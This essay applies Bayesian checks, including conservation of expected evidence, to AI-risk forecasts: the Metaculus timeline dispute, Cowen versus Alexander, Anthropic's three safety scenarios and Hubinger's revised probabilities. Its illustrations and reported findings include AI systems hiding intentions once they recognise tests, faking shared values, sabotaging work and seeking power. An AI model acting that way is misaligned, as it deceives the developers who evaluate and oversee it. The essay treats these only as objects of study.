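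Another sign is that a word in the claim changes meaning after the result. A reader can score the result under both definitions, and ask whether the person making the claim would have proposed the new one if the result had gone the other way. For example, Jotto999 had insisted that only precise forecasts, stated in advance, count as a forecasting track record. One reader noticed that Jotto999 then shared Garfinkel's post, which judged Yudkowsky's "track record" by much looser statements. Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's examples weren't a forecasting track record either. That fits his definition, but it means he can't use those examples to show that Yudkowsky's forecasting record is bad.

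Finally, a holder may give wide forecasts when someone could score them but sound certain when she recommends action. A reader can check for this by working out which probabilities her advice requires. Suppose she says that the chance of an AI catastrophe could be anything from 0.1% to 50%, and also that the government must ban a technology. If the ban does more good than harm only when the chance exceeds 10%, her range doesn't show whether the ban is justified. She may want to guard against the worst case, but then she has to say so and also consider the worst case for the ban.

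### When both results count as support

A reader can sometimes catch a contradiction before the result arrives by asking what each possible result would show. In an invented example, a risk model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a new AI system misbehaving in its tests, and a rival model assigns 0.3. If the system misbehaves, the odds favoring the risk model over its rival double. The models' probabilities for a clean test must be 0.4 and 0.7, so a clean test multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

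A reader who starts with even odds will therefore give the risk model a probability of 67% if she sees misbehaviour and 36% if she doesn't. She expects misbehaviour with a probability of 0.45, halfway between the two models' forecasts. Weighting these two beliefs by the chance of each result gives 0.45 × 67% + 0.55 × 36%, which is 50%, where she started. The rule that her expected later belief must equal her current one is called conservation of expected evidence. It means that a result can make her more confident in the model only if the other result would make her less confident.

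Suppose the risk model's holder says that a clean test would support her model too, because a dangerous system would hide its intentions. For a clean test to double her odds, she would have to assign it a probability of 1.4, twice the rival's 0.7, which is impossible. Even to leave her odds unchanged, she would have to assign it 0.7, but she has already assigned 0.6 to misbehaviour, and the two can't total more than 1. She can predict concealment by assigning 0.8 to a clean test, but that leaves only 0.2 for open misbehaviour, which would then multiply her odds by 0.67.

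In a talk about AI motives, one speaker complained that some people "want to have things both ways" because they learn a lot from failures to control AI and nothing from successes. Developers can make the opposite mistake by saying that a clean test shows their system is safe and that a failed test shows their safety checks are working. If they would treat either result as evidence of safety, their conclusion doesn't depend on the test.

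The two results needn't be equally informative, though. If the risk model gives sabotage a 2% chance and its rival gives it 0.1%, one act of sabotage multiplies the odds in favor of the risk model by 20, while a clean test multiplies them by 0.98. Someone can therefore consistently be alarmed by the sabotage and almost unmoved by the clean test. She would contradict herself only if she counted the clean test as evidence for the risk model.

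### When new information changes what a result means

People can also have good reasons for reinterpreting a result. Suppose the AI system passes its tests, and its developer then finds records showing that the system recognised them as tests. We can split each of the earlier forecasts by whether the system recognises the tests. Both models assign a 50% chance to recognition, but it affects the system's behaviour only in the risk model.

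| | Misbehaves if it doesn't recognise the tests | Misbehaves if it does | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rival | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If nobody knows whether the system recognised the tests, a clean result multiplies the risk model's odds by 0.57, as before. If the system did recognise them, the factor is 0.7/0.7, or 1, so the holder is right that the clean result doesn't count against her model, though it doesn't support it either. If the records had shown that the system took the tests for real work, the factor would have been 0.1/0.7, or 0.14, which is much worse for her model than the 0.57 before she checked.

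An honest reinterpretation needs its own evidence. The developer's records would qualify, but "it must have known, or it would have misbehaved" would not, because that assumes the model is true. The holder should also apply the correction when it weakens her case. If the system had misbehaved after recognising the tests, the factor would still have been 1, and she would have had to give up the doubling she expected.

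### The dispute over the Metaculus forecasts

In April 2022, Metaculus forecasters moved up their date for a weak form of general AI by about five years. Yudkowsky wondered publicly whether it might be saner to forecast what their forecast would be in three years. DeepMind then presented Gato, a single system that could handle language and play games, and by 12 May the date had moved up by about another five years. Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't changed his own view, and mocked people who needed such obvious evidence to change theirs.

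Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can predict when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that forecasters who want credit must publish their predictions in advance, make them clear enough for people to agree on what happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky hadn't done this for AI timelines, though Jotto999 praised him for betting on AI with Christiano and with the economist Bryan Caplan.

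Yudkowsky replied that his April remark had implied that Metaculus would move again within three years, and he claimed it as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". By then Metaculus had moved its date for general AI from 2052 to 2035. Yudkowsky had also written in December 2021 that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median date for general AI well before 2050. Bensinger, who was defending him, first conceded that Yudkowsky had said nothing clear in advance, then corrected himself because of this statement.

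The April remark deserves almost no credit as a prediction. If the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten the remark, as one reader, Eli Tyre, pointed out. Another reader thought most Metaculus users would also have expected a five-year shortening within three years, and put the chance of another one at 80%. If 80% was the usual estimate, even someone certain of a shortening would have gained at most a factor of 1.25 over it.

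"Well before 2050" is better because it gives a date and rules out some outcomes. But it gives no probability for any particular year, and Bensinger thought it should change a reader's beliefs only slightly. Yudkowsky had said he avoided such numbers because he feared they would be worse than his intuitions. That is a reason not to publish a forecast, but it leaves other people little to give him credit for.

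His criticism of Metaculus has a sound basis. If anyone can tell in advance which way a forecast will move, the forecasters are violating conservation of expected evidence and should move it now. He could have tested this by predicting the direction and size of the next few changes. The median date for general AI was 2036 in July 2022, moved to 2043 that September, and later moved back to 2038, so its direction was not as predictable as he suggested.

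A large shift also doesn't prove that the forecasters had been slow. David Johnston, one of them, moved his date from 2034 to 2026 because of Gato. The question required a single system that could do both language tasks and games, and before Gato he had doubted that anyone would bother to build one soon. Kokotajlo still thought that Metaculus should have moved earlier, since Gato only combined methods that researchers had already published.

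### From "nobody can foresee this" to "the risk is small"

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander describes people who say that nobody has any idea how AI will turn out, then confidently conclude that it will be fine. He calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy and accuses the economist Tyler Cowen, whose blog Marginal Revolution is the "MR" of the title, of committing it.

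Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody can foresee the medium- or long-term effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring, including religious wars and science. In his view, destruction is easier to imagine than how society might adapt, so people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

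Cowen still supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and has funded some of it. He also has a separate argument for going ahead with AI. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that staying on the ground isn't possible, because the long period of American security and slow technological change is ending anyway. He adds that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity, and that if America waits, China may take the lead.

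Alexander considered three arguments that uncertainty implies safety and could find no good one. The first uses a base rate, that about a hundred major inventions have failed to kill everyone. A pessimist can answer that about a dozen times in human evolution a more intelligent species has arisen, and each time it wiped out its predecessor. The second is that extinction is one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1% chance. Alexander applies the same reasoning to a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People could list a hundred things the aliens might want, but nothing makes them equally likely. The third is that whatever nobody has proved has no chance of being true. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

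Alexander's charge succeeds against one part of Cowen's essay. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility", which is a claim about how likely it is, and someone with no idea how AI will go can't know that. Alexander asks him for a number and gives his own, 33%. But Alexander's general rule, that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance, is also flawed, because incompatible statements such as "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" can't all have a 50% chance.

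Cowen's other reasons also need forecasts. He expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He allows that people can predict the short term, which may cover the rivalry with China, but he says nobody can foresee the balance of good and bad effects. He could fix this by saying how likely extinction would have to be before he changed his advice. Even if people have to choose some course of action, it matters which one is most likely to turn out well.

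Some of Cowen's critics claim more than they can support. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points out that an engineer can foresee a meltdown in a badly designed reactor without foreseeing how nuclear power will change history. This is true, but the engineer relies on well-tested physics. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that Cowen also considered recent AI progress unpredictable, and that the people who predicted it correctly are the ones who now worry. Their success makes them more credible about progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute's near-zero correlations give little reason to trust them more about extinction.

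Cowen has complained that two decades of discussion haven't produced a single formal model of the danger. A critic answered with several models by AI researchers. Cowen could fairly reply that these forecast how soon or how fast AI will advance, not whether it will kill people. But he should say what kind of model would satisfy him before anyone builds it.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The same checks apply to a document that states its uncertainty from the start. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the intermediate ones, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.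 The document calls a wide range of scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities for the three kinds.

It is more definite about AI progress. It puts the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade, by March 2033, at more than 10%. Compared with a sceptic's forecast of 1%, the Bayes factor in its favour will be at least 10 if that happens and at most 0.91 if it doesn't. It also suggests that the computing power used to train the largest models might grow about a thousandfold in five years, which can be checked in 2028. Neither result will show which of the three scenarios is real.

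The document is vacuous about how likely each scenario is. When a reader asked, an Anthropic employee declined to give official figures but thought that the staff averaged out near "a uniform prior over possibilities". If that means a third for each scenario, it would be the even model again. But this was a personal estimate, so it would be unfair to score the company on it.

Anthropic says its view might shift if its safety methods repeatedly failed, which would be a key sign of a pessimistic scenario. It also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic gave this warning beforehand, and it still allows some results to count as evidence, though it can sound like an excuse prepared for any result. The invented figures below give each scenario's probabilities for the next few years of safety testing.

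| Scenario | Systems pass very hard tests | Failures that developers fix with great effort | Failures that persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Intermediate | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Someone who starts by giving each scenario a one-third probability would raise the pessimistic one to 62% if failures persist, or the intermediate one to 67% if developers fix them. If systems pass the tests, the optimistic scenario rises to 50%, but the pessimistic one falls only to 31%. Anthropic hopes that interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a network performs, could distinguish the optimistic scenario from the pessimistic one. It considers this nearly impossible by other methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. To make that hope testable, Anthropic would have to say what its researchers expect to find inside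 a network under each scenario.

The document is firmer in its advice than in its forecast, saying that Anthropic should always act as though a pessimistic scenario may be real unless it has sufficient evidence otherwise. This is a sensible precaution, but the document doesn't define "sufficient". One reader complained that a uniform prior leaves enough "wiggle room" to justify building larger systems whatever anyone argues, since Anthropic can always appeal to a different scenario. In the document's defence, one policy can be the best in several scenarios, and it does say that a pessimistic scenario would call for preventing the development of dangerous AI. But it names no result that would require Anthropic to stop its own work, and a company that earns money from AI has a motive not to name one.

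Anthropic planned to fill part of this gap with public commitments to develop more capable systems only if it could meet safety standards. Its later policy required security measures called ASL-3 as soon as it could no longer rule out that a system needed them. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that the measures Anthropic had ready for Claude Opus 4 met the ASL-3 standard only because the company had changed the standard. He infers this from the change, and he says outsiders have to trust Anthropic a good deal to rule out that it breached its policy. An outside auditor could settle this by checking the measures against both versions of the standard.

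*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later essay by Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2025), contains actual probabilities. Hubinger considers current systems fairly well aligned but has seen little evidence against the possibility that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme. In early 2024 he had put numbers on three ways training might produce dangerous goals.

| Possible cause of dangerous goals | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Chance in 2025 |
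|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, at a large enough scale | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reward-based training that brings out a harmful persona | 10–15% | No new figure |
| Reward-based training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | No new figure |

He says he lowered the first figure because larger systems trained only to predict text had not developed goals of their own. Calculated from the midpoints, his odds fell to about 0.4 times their earlier value. So evidence can move his view in the reassuring direction.

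The other two rows look more suspicious, because the worry could seem to survive whether or not researchers find misbehaviour. Developers have already found systems that pretend to share their values, but Hubinger calls this the easy version of the problem, because the systems revealed that they were pretending. He hasn't lowered the last figure because developers have done little training on long real-world tasks. But he and his co-authors described the worry in 2019, long before these results, and it concerns a kind of training that developers are now approaching, such as training AI to run a business for profit. If they do a lot of such training and no power-seeking appears, he will have to lower his figure. One reader of the essay is already more hopeful, because AI systems have turned out more human-like than earlier pessimists expected.

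Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, is equally cautious in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their systems aren't really superhuman. The 2023 document already said that the most serious problems might arise only near human level, so this isn't a new excuse. But AI beats people at some tasks and not at others, so he would have to specify which abilities count before the systems have them. Hubinger's revision is a small shift toward optimism by one employee. It can't show whether Anthropic's weights have changed, because the company's document didn't give any.

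### Making evasion harder

The simplest safeguard is to write down likelihoods for every possible result, with a date, before the result is known. A table like the one for the three scenarios would be enough. Someone who thinks publishing her forecast would be harmful can leave a sealed copy with a person both sides trust. Anyone who later changes a model should date the new version and credit it only for results after that date. The old version's record stays unchanged, and readers can count the versions.

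A researcher should also state what would change her mind, and by how much. Suppose she puts the danger from long real-world tasks at 22%, and promises to lower it to 10% if auditors find no power-seeking in such systems by 2029. If she thinks a clean audit has a 70% chance, then by conservation of expected evidence she must raise her estimate to 50% if the auditors do find power-seeking, because 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% is 22%. If she thinks 50% is too high, she has to revise one of her other numbers before the audit.

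Someone other than Anthropic should judge the result. In a small prediction market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, traders bet on which of the three scenarios the company will say it is in before 2030. They gave 56% to intermediate, 11% to optimistic, 4% to pessimistic and 29% to no such statement. Outsiders would record what Anthropic says, but Anthropic would still decide which scenario is real. A stronger arrangement would be to name independent researchers in advance, pay them the same whatever they conclude, and have them settle the unclear definitions before they see any test results.
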